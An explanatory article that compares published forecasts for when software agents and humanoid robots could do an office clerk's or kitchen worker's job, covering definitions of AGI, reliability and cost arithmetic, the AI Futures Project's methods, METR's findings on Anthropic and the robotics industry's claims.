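# When AI agents and humanoid robots could do a human worker's job: the forecasts, the case for short timelines and the track record

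## What would count as an agent or a robot at the level of a human worker?

Companies are building software agents and humanoid robots to do work that people now do for wages, and they already sell early versions of both. A software agent works through a computer, where it reads messages, opens files and fills in forms. A humanoid robot does physical work with arms and hands. Researchers, investors and professional forecasters have published dates for when such machines will match a human worker, ranging from 2027 to after 2050. The dates differ partly because people disagree about the technology, but much of the spread arises because they are forecasting different events.

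### Software agents

The core of a software agent is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. On its own, a language model can only write. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he believes engineers now broadly share. The model writes a request for an action, such as searching a mailbox. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model then writes its next request. The loop stops when a set condition is met, for instance when the model reports that it has reached the goal. The earlier steps stay in the text and serve as short-term memory. For long-term memory, Willison would give the model further tools, and a simple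 example would be a tool that saves and retrieves notes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same words. Willison (2025) heard Hannah Moran, an Anthropic employee, define agents as "models using tools in a loop" at a conference in May 2025. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that its customers use the term less consistently. Some mean a fully autonomous system that works for long periods, while others mean a system that follows a more prescribed course.

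Business people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff. In September 2025 Willison called that kind of agent science fiction, arguing that software can't take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it as a person can. Vendors still sell the idea. The Star's *Meet the new AI coworker who won’t stop snitching to your boss* (2026) describes Junior, a product with its own phone number, email address and Slack account, which its maker offers to companies as a colleague for US$2,000 a month. Those features show that an agent can be set up in a company's office systems as a worker would be, but neither they nor the maker's description can establish whether it does the worker's job.

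### Humanoid robots

In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a humanoid robot as one that looks like a person, with a head, a body, legs, two arms and hands with fingers. More than 100 companies make them. The term can sensibly include general-purpose machines with a roughly human upper body on wheels, since a robot that washes dishes on a flat floor hardly needs legs.

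Motors move a humanoid robot's joints. Cameras, position sensors in the joints and sometimes touch sensors in the fingers supply information about the limbs and the objects around them. The hands matter most for employment, because many jobs consist largely of handling things.

Goldberg points out that "humanoid" describes only a robot's shape. A control model directs the body's movements. One leading type is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Goldberg mentions agentic coding as an alternative that researchers are exploring, in which a language model writes and revises the code that directs the robot. A person can also steer the robot remotely, which engineers call teleoperation. A video of a teleoperated robot provides evidence about its body and hands, but hardly any about its control model.

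### Demonstration, reliability, cost and scale

"AI will do office work by 2028" could mean that a system does the work once in a demonstration, does it reliably, does it for less than a person costs, or does it across much of the economy. Years may separate these events. Two ordinary jobs can illustrate the differences. An accounts clerk receives several hundred supplier invoices a month, checks each against the purchase order, enters it in the accounting system, works out which invoices are missing and writes to the suppliers until they send them. A kitchen worker clears the tables after a meal, scrapes and stacks the plates, loads the dishwasher, scrubs the pans that don't fit, wipes the surfaces and puts everything away.

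A demonstration needs only one success under conditions that the developer chooses. An agent might enter twenty tidy invoices, or a robot might clear four plates in a kitchen where it has practised. This shows that the task is possible, which can be newsworthy, but it is weak evidence of how the system would perform on an ordinary working day. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives IBM's Watson as an example of a system that excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings that differed from its training.

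Reliability is harder because small failure rates compound. Suppose an invoice takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time but never catches its own mistakes. It will get 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of invoices right, so nearly one in five will be wrong. At 99.9% per step, one in fifty will be wrong. Real agents can check their work, which helps, but their errors may also cluster. For example, an agent may get every invoice from one unusual supplier wrong, which is harder to spot. In the kitchen, suppose a robot has to pick up 60 things after a meal and drops one in a hundred. It will drop something at about 45% of meals. If it drops one in a thousand, it will still drop something at about one meal in seventeen, and some of those accidents will leave broken glass on the floor.

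Published measures often set a bar well below this. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a survey question on when a model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. A model that only just met that bar would fail one such task in five. Few employers would accept that failure rate from a clerk, though many would use the model under supervision.

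Success at the separate tasks in a job also doesn't show that a system can do the whole job. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which presents a benchmark based on real freelance projects, cites a study by Patwardhan and colleagues in which models came close to human performance on particular kinds of task, including writing, web search and administration. It argues that such results do not measure whether an AI can complete a whole project. Reading an invoice, for example, is a well-defined task with a right answer, but the clerk also has to chase missing invoices, which involves working out whom to ask, whether the supplier's excuse is plausible and when to bother a manager.

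*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from January 2025, uses Amdahl's law to show how much the untidy part of a job matters. If half of a person's time goes on tasks that AI makes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even a thousandfold gain on the same half leaves the overall speed-up below 2. A firm whose agent enters invoices instantly but can't chase them still needs a clerk, although the clerk is more productive.

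The next test is cost, which includes more than the price of running the system. In an invented example, a clerk on $30 an hour spends three minutes on an invoice, which costs $1.50. An agent does it for 10 cents, a person spends a minute checking the result (50 cents), and 2% of invoices go wrong at $20 each to repair (40 cents on average). The total is $1.00, so the agent is cheaper, but if the check takes two minutes, the saving disappears. Cost therefore depends partly on reliability, since an unreliable agent takes up the time of the person it was meant to free. A robot's buyer must also spread the purchase price over the hours it works. A dishwashing robot could pay for itself in a restaurant, which has dishes all day, but never in a household, which may have only an hour's worth. At a robotics conference that Goldberg attended in 2026, one panellist argued that humanoid labour would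 cost more than human wages, especially in places like China.

Using agents or robots at scale also requires organisations to change, which takes time. AI as Normal Technology cites the 40 years that electric power took to replace steam in factories, and Waymo, which began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Once one agent can run an invoice desk, its developer can run many copies, given enough chips, whereas somebody has to manufacture, deliver and maintain every kitchen robot. But the copied agent still needs permission to access a company's accounts, and Willison's point about accountability applies here too, because someone has to answer for a payment to a fraudster.

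### Clerk-level agents, drop-in remote workers and AGI

A clerk-level agent is a software agent that can do most of an ordinary office worker's computer tasks with no more supervision than that worker gets. An agent that drafts every reminder but waits for a person to approve each one needs too much supervision to qualify, however good the drafts are.

The term "drop-in remote worker" comes from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024). It means an agent that a company can take on as it would a remote employee, with the same tools, messages and instructions. He thought that the models of the time lacked three things. The first was onboarding, since GPT-4 was like a clever new hire five minutes into the job who had read none of the company's documents. The second was the ability to use a computer as a person does, including joining calls and working in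 ordinary applications. The third was the ability to think for longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one), the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of human thought, while several months of work would take millions.

The two terms overlap but are not equivalent. An agent that could do most of a clerk's tasks, but only after engineers had spent half a year connecting it to the accounting system, would be clerk-level but hardly "drop-in". Aschenbrenner expected the difference to affect how fast AI spreads. He argued that firms must make tedious changes to their workflows to use weaker models, while a drop-in worker avoids most of those changes, so firms might still be fitting the weaker models when the better one arrives. Economic effects could then come in a jump. This only partly answers the objection that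 electric power spread slowly, because a drop-in worker would remove the technical work of integration but leave law, liability and habit in place. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* adds that slow adoption need not mean that AI lacks ability, but if inertia in particular is holding firms back, the systems may not yet be flexible enough to fit in as a new hire would.

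Most published dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for an agent or a robot at the level of a human worker. AGI has no agreed definition. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, uses one of the most demanding definitions, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI".

| Term | Work covered | Standard | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk-level agent | Most of an ordinary office worker's computer tasks | An ordinary worker, under the same supervision | None |
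| Drop-in remote worker, as Aschenbrenner uses it | Jobs that people can do remotely | Completes weeks-long projects independently after onboarding | None stated |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
| AGI, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* | More than 95% of economic activity, including future jobs | Can replace people | Must be cost-effective |
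| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as top human experts | None stated |

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, a system fails if it falls short in even one occupation, such as tax law, so an agent could do all the work of the invoice desk and still be far from AGI. The definition's cost limit, however, is lenient. A system that costs four times as much as human labour could qualify, even though the accounts department would have good reason to keep its clerk.

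A definition can also be too strict in one way and too loose in another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this criticism of the definition used on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The definition includes robotics, which lags, so a system that does remote jobs well might not qualify. It also leaves out the ability to pursue a goal over a long period, so a system might qualify but be unable to do most remote jobs.

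### How to read a forecast

A usable forecast has an event, a date and a probability, and often a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey has all of these. Its median expert gave an 80% probability that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. It need not be the most likely year. The survey's probabilities are also conditional. Multiplying them by 0.8 removes the condition and gives a chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing one half somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the survey reports medians of separate answers. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" is therefore a poor summary of the survey, since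 the typical expert gave AGI a somewhat less than even chance of arriving by then.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also sets a political condition. Its dates now assume that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. The forecasters admit that they were unclear about this before. Their supplementary material implied that they had adjusted for such slowdowns, but some of them had assumed the opposite. They consider the conditional date more informative than a guess about how much slowing will occur. That is reasonable, but anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible should expect the event somewhat later than the published date.

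The same update shows why a single date doesn't fully describe a forecaster's view. One of its authors used a model that gave a 70% chance of an "Automated Coder" by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He thought the model was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He still thought the milestone was more likely than not by January 2030, but the chance of it arriving after January 2035 rose from just over 10% to 20%.

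Votes and slogans carry less information. At Goldberg's conference, about 80% of some 3,000 attendees rejected the proposition that humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. The proposition was about how many workers robots would replace, so a person who voted no could still expect a reliable kitchen robot in 2035. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that people redefine their terms between forecasts, so comparisons over time can mislead. FutureSearch, which tracks forecasts of when machines could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, says that famous people in AI seldom make specific predictions and seldom update those they make.

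### Why the office and the kitchen may get different dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that sensing and moving feel effortless to humans because they are the product of a billion years of evolution, whereas abstract thought feels hard because it is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are not yet good at it. On this view, machines should be able to process invoices before they can work in a kitchen.

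Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that speakers at a December 2025 conference warned that many robots that can do a backflip still struggle with stairs or a glass of water. These are all physical tasks, so a simple contrast between mind and body does not explain the difference. Goldberg separates locomotion and acrobatics, at which robots are very good, from dexterity, at which they remain far behind people. In May 2026 he said that they still couldn't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. A backflip mostly requires control of the robot's own body, which its engineers know exactly, whereas a stack of greasy plates is different every evening.

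AI as Normal Technology argues that Moravec's paradox has no predictive power. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The tasks they do study will therefore show an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty, whether or not it holds for tasks in general. The history also fits the paradox poorly. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem that was easy for people and hard for machines, until deep learning brought a sudden advance around 2012. Reasoning proved easy for computers in closed domains such as chess but much harder in open-ended ones.

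The objection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law. It also applies within office work, where entering invoices is close to a closed domain and chasing unpaid ones is open-ended. But it does not show that office work and physical work will be automated at the same time. Besides whatever judgement the job takes, a kitchen robot, unlike an invoice agent, needs competent hands and a factory to make it, and it must sell at a price somebody will pay. Aschenbrenner, whose 2027 date for AGI is among the earliest, meant jobs that people can do remotely, and he allowed that robotics might take longer.

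## What dates have forecasters given?

In November 2026, the open forecasts for office agents ranged from early 2027 to the middle of the century, and those for humanoid robots from 2028 to some time after 2050. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2027 looked extreme when he published it, but one well-known group of forecasters moved to the same year that November, mainly because of a report on the pace of AI research inside Anthropic.

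### Office agents

People who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in February 2026 that AI would be able to do most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by February to August 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, as quoted in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026).

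Anthropic has also given early 2027 as a date for "powerful AI", which Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judges that date unlikely. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says the prediction is imprecise and lacks intermediate predictions that outsiders could use to check it along the way.

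OpenAI has the narrower goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company sees itself as "making strong progress" towards this goal, and that such a researcher could advance work on deep learning and alignment. A company can set a goal that it thinks it has only a moderate chance of reaching.

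The best-known early date from outside the companies comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a cheap AI remote worker goes on sale in July 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, has AI surpass human level in mid-2027 and automate most of the economy by about 2029. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 as the central estimate.

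Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its dates both later and earlier. In January 2026 it expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update made only a slight change.

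Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

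In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees with the direction of this change but not with all of it. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is much more cautious. In October 2025 he said that agents that could work like an employee or an intern were about a decade away. The surveys give even later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median is 2050, and the year with even odds in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers is 2042.

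| Who | When stated | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Drop-in remote worker | Around 2027 | Past trends continue |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Shortly after 2027 | None stated |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Cheap remote worker on sale | July 2027 | One scenario; the authors' medians were later |
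| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that work like an employee or intern | About a decade | None stated |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Most professional tasks | February to August 2027 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| OpenAI | 2026 | AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
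| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated |

Hardly any of these forecasts are for the arrival of a clerk-level agent. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could do a clerk's computer work, so a clerk-level agent should arrive no later than that, and possibly years earlier. A forecast for an automated AI researcher is less informative, because such a system could be superb at designing experiments and still be poor at chasing a supplier for a missing invoice. It bears on the clerk's job only if automated researchers would soon build systems that can do everything else.

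### How the AI Futures Project arrives at its dates

The AI Futures Project shows more of its working than any other forecaster in the table. Its original model extrapolated METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding task that AI can complete. The forecasters then judged what length would amount to an Automated Coder, and the forecast depends heavily on that judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, and at that rate the change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

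*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calls this a huge weakness, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. Its authors now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they track uplift minus 1 and, in the simplest version of the method, assume it doubles at a constant rate. The forecast then depends on today's uplift, the doubling time, and the uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

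In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average. With an uplift of 1.2, the same calculation puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2029. With an uplift of 4, it arrives in September 2027, about twenty months earlier.

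In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more kinds of coding task. The model also tracks the supply of computing power and AI's effect on the pace of research. The forecasters combine the uplift method with the older time-horizon method and a third based on revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The forecasters extrapolate this relation to the revenue they expect a company with an Automated Coder would have.

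Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods gave basically the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. But one person chose the parameters for all three, so I would give their agreement less weight than agreement between independent measurements.

The update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's output before setting his own uplift parameters. He also puts his dates later than the model's, partly because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes and partly because a shortage of training data could slow progress.

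The November forecast starts from METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times the rate seen before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the same calculation puts the speed-up from AI at only 1.24.

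Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated from the 1.7 in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
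| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date, February, is the least reliable. The forecasters ran their August model many times with different parameters and kept the runs that matched METR's speed-up estimate. But even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The February date comes from a small, unusual subset of the model's runs, and if the model was wrong about the past three months, its forecast for the next three may be wrong too. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, they got a later date. They say they published in a hurry and could not establish why the model had failed.

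The other methods are simpler and still give dates of 2027 or 2028. However, most of them depend on the same source, information about Anthropic from its own data and staff.

### What the surveys measure

Survey respondents each use their own model of progress, so the results don't come from a single model. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI also depends on when the panel agrees that a system qualifies. Experts can argue about that for years, so agreement may come well after the system first works.

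AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks some for the years by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. It then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the survey's 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others from the same pool were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. Respondents evidently had no settled view of when automation would arrive. The surveys still show that many researchers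 are far from expecting it this decade, but the difference between 2042 and 2050 means little.

### Humanoid robots

The robot forecasts are less precise, and most of them reach the public through journalists. UnHerd reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in an Oxford lecture that by April 2028 bipedal robots would "begin to do useful work in the real world" alongside human tradespeople. A year earlier, he had written that an Amazon paper on a specialised warehouse system should temper short-term expectations for two-legged robots, but that he would have to admit he was wrong if they arrived together with a generally capable intelligence. His robot forecast therefore seems to depend on when he expects generally capable AI.

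Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, makes the same link. He told The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that a robot could assemble others like itself in less than two years. He says existing AI can already chain dexterous acts into complex tasks once robots can perform those acts reliably, which is the hard part.

Chinese manufacturers talk about a "ChatGPT moment", when robots will reliably do everyday tasks in unfamiliar places. Wang He, Galbot's chief technology officer, thinks this could come before the end of 2028, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet. Wang Xiaogang, who heads ACE Robotics, expects robots with AI to be on a path to broad commercial scale in four to five years.

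Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, gives a wider range of 2 to 10 years for humanoids to reach the mass market, according to Minfin, citing Bloomberg. Parkiet reports that he has also proposed a test for the turning point, in which a robot should correctly perform 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments with only spoken or written instructions. That would be a great advance on today's robots, whose accuracy, he says, drops sharply when someone moves the objects slightly. But it is a low standard for employment, like the 80% success rate often used for software agents.

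Other forecasts are for the number of robots. An Economist leader, which Infobae published in Spanish, reports that experts expect the first million humanoids in American homes in 5 to 15 years, or between about 2031 and 2041. It predicts that robots will start in kitchens and laundry rooms, where the tasks are simple and don't require a machine strong enough to be dangerous. Minfin also cites JPMorgan's forecast that worldwide shipments of humanoids will reach 1.75 million in 2030, up from 18,000 in 2025 and an expected 60,000 in 2026. Morgan Stanley forecasts a billion humanoids by 2050, and Elon Musk expects 100 billion within two decades.

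Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992 and whose former company sold thousands of them to factories, takes the opposite view. In March 2025 he made predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036, and restated them in his annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system.

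He accepts that dexterity may improve markedly, but argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. He also argues that the danger from a falling robot grows roughly with the cube of its weight. Many manufacturers now make lighter robots, but these can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed.

At the roboticists' conference, Nautilus adds, the majority against the proposition about 2050 grew after the audience had heard the debate.

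| Who | When stated | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | March 2025, restated January 2026 | Robots in use have dexterity comparable to human hands | Not by 2036 | None |
| Brooks | March 2025, restated January 2026 | Walking humanoids safe close to people | Not by 2036 | No new types of mechanical system |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | A billion humanoids | 2050 | None stated |
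| Clark | 2026 | Bipedal robots begin useful work with tradespeople | April 2028 | None stated |
| Roboticists at a conference | 2026 | Humanoids replace most human workers | About 80% voted against 2050 | None |
| Gajewski | 2026 | Robot that assembles its own siblings | Less than two years | Progress in robot models matches that of language models |
| Wang He, Galbot | 2026 | Reliable everyday tasks in unfamiliar places | By the end of 2028 | Training data and robot models converge |
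| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | 2026 | Path to broad commercial scale | 4–5 years | None stated |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | 2026 | Mass market | 2–10 years | Robots pass his 80% test |
| Experts cited by The Economist | 2026 | First million humanoids in American homes | 5–15 years | None stated |
| JPMorgan | 2026 | 1.75 million shipped in a year | 2030 | None stated |
| Musk | Reported 2026 | 100 billion humanoids | Within two decades | None stated |

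### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Forecasts about robots differ a great deal in what they predict. Clark's would come true if a few two-legged machines carried plasterboard on building sites in 2028, so it doesn't conflict with the roboticists' vote about 2050. JPMorgan's forecast is about sales, and a robot can be sold without doing any work. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times.

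The Economist's forecast of a million household robots could also come true without showing that a robot can do a domestic worker's job. Brooks points out that companies' current plans for robots in homes all involve a remote human operator. A million robots steered by people in low-wage countries would satisfy the forecast and might be useful to their owners, but people would still be doing the work.

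The meaning of "humanoid" may also change. Brooks expects manufacturers to give their machines wheels, grippers or a third arm and still call them humanoid robots. If they do, some of today's optimistic forecasts will come true only in name, because the machines will be quite unlike those the forecasters had in mind.

Some disagreements remain after we allow for all this. Clark expects bipedal robots to work with tradespeople in 2028, while Brooks expects walking humanoids to be unsafe near people into 2036. They cannot both be right unless somebody invents the new mechanical systems that Brooks mentions or the tradespeople keep a safe distance from the robots. Wang He's date for reliable everyday work is also hard to reconcile with Brooks's view of robot hands.

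Differences in definition don't seem to be the main reason that forecasts for office agents disagree. Suleyman's "most professional tasks" is an easier standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. But Lifland and colleagues give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the Institute's median expert gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, even though Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding on quality.

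### Different views of the trend

Some of the remaining gap comes from what each forecast assumed and when it was made. The AI Futures forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The Institute's experts could consider regulation, war or a collapse in investment, had to allow time for the panel to agree, and answered months before METR's report. These differences probably don't add up to more than a decade. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving and whether the improvement will speed up.

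Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after he read METR's report, which suggests how much a forecaster's view of the trend can affect the date. thezvi thinks people who changed their minds so sharply should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. One could also conclude that another report might move such a forecast back.

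The deepest disagreement is over how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to accelerate AI research, which produces better AI, which accelerates research further. On this view, the dates for the various definitions fall close together, because an AI researcher is soon followed by an AI that can do all other desk work. So they can expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still see a substantial chance that all white-collar work will be automated before that year ends. Someone who expects steadier progress could put an excellent AI programmer in 2028 and an agent that can run an invoice desk alone in 2035, so for them the exact definition matters much more.

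METR's findings support the first half of the feedback argument better than the second. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. But human researchers remained in control, and most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant, so research without humans is still a forecast.

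Robot forecasters disagree in a similar way about whether progress in software will make robots better with their hands. Gajewski and Clark think that better AI will remove many of the obstacles. Brooks thinks that the obstacles are in the data and the machinery, where a better planner would help little. To reach JPMorgan's forecast of 1.75 million in 2030 from 60,000 in 2026, humanoid shipments must grow by about 130% a year. They are growing faster than that now, but from a tiny base. SpaceX's total of Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very high for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid shipments would reach only about 220,000 in 2030. This is probably too pessimistic, because robots are easier to mass-produce than rocket launches, but it shows how much growth JPMorgan's figure assumes.

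### Commercial interest

Early dates help companies that sell AI or robots attract investors, customers and staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 for what could be the largest share offering ever. Unitree's shares rose by more than 400% on their first day of trading in August, and the company planned to spend nearly half of the money it raised on AI models. In the forecast, its founder tells investors that AI models are what robots still lack.

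Financial interest can't explain all the early dates, however. The AI Futures Project sells neither agents nor robots, and it wants companies to pause or slow the development that it expects to reach its goal in 2027. Its evidence is less independent, because METR's study relied on data from Anthropic and interviews with its staff. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access to their models, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. The study's benchmark scores are probably more reliable than its other evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive, which is much easier to doubt because people are poor judges of their own productivity and these users' employer is about to sell shares.

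The companies' commercial interests may have affected how they word their forecasts more than which years they name. Suleyman, Amodei and Anthropic name years close to those of the AI Futures Project, but they give no probabilities and usually no test that an outsider could apply. For example, a prediction that AI "could" surpass almost everyone "shortly after" 2027 is almost impossible to prove wrong.

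The link between commercial interest and early dates looks stronger in robotics. Gajewski and Wang He, who give two of the earliest dates, both work for robotics companies, while the roboticists at the conference were overwhelmingly sceptical even about 2050. Brooks mentions that a humanoid company's chief executive promised robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That is roughly 13 million robots, more than seven times JPMorgan's forecast for worldwide sales that year.

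Sceptics can have interests too. Nautilus asked Ken Goldberg whether roboticists might play down their field because they feared a backlash against too much hype. He didn't think so, and said people who work with robots know their limitations. Patryk Szymczak, whose Polish company is developing a humanoid, told Parkiet that a humanoid in every home was extremely unrealistic. But he favours machines on wheels or tracks for industry and rescue work, so the remark suits his plans.

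Doubts about humanoids are more telling when they come from the people selling them, who are arguing against their own interest. Brooks cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which one founder after another tried to lower expectations at a humanoid industry event. Kaan Dogrusoz, the chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that was the right idea before the technology was ready.

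## How close are today's agents to doing a clerk's job?

The best agents of late 2026 can do many of a clerk's separate tasks well enough for an employer to use the results. They still fail too often, and overlook too many of their own failures, to do the whole job with only the supervision a clerk gets. The best scores in the main tests range from about 11% to 74%, largely because the tests cover different kinds of work and differ in how strict the marking is.

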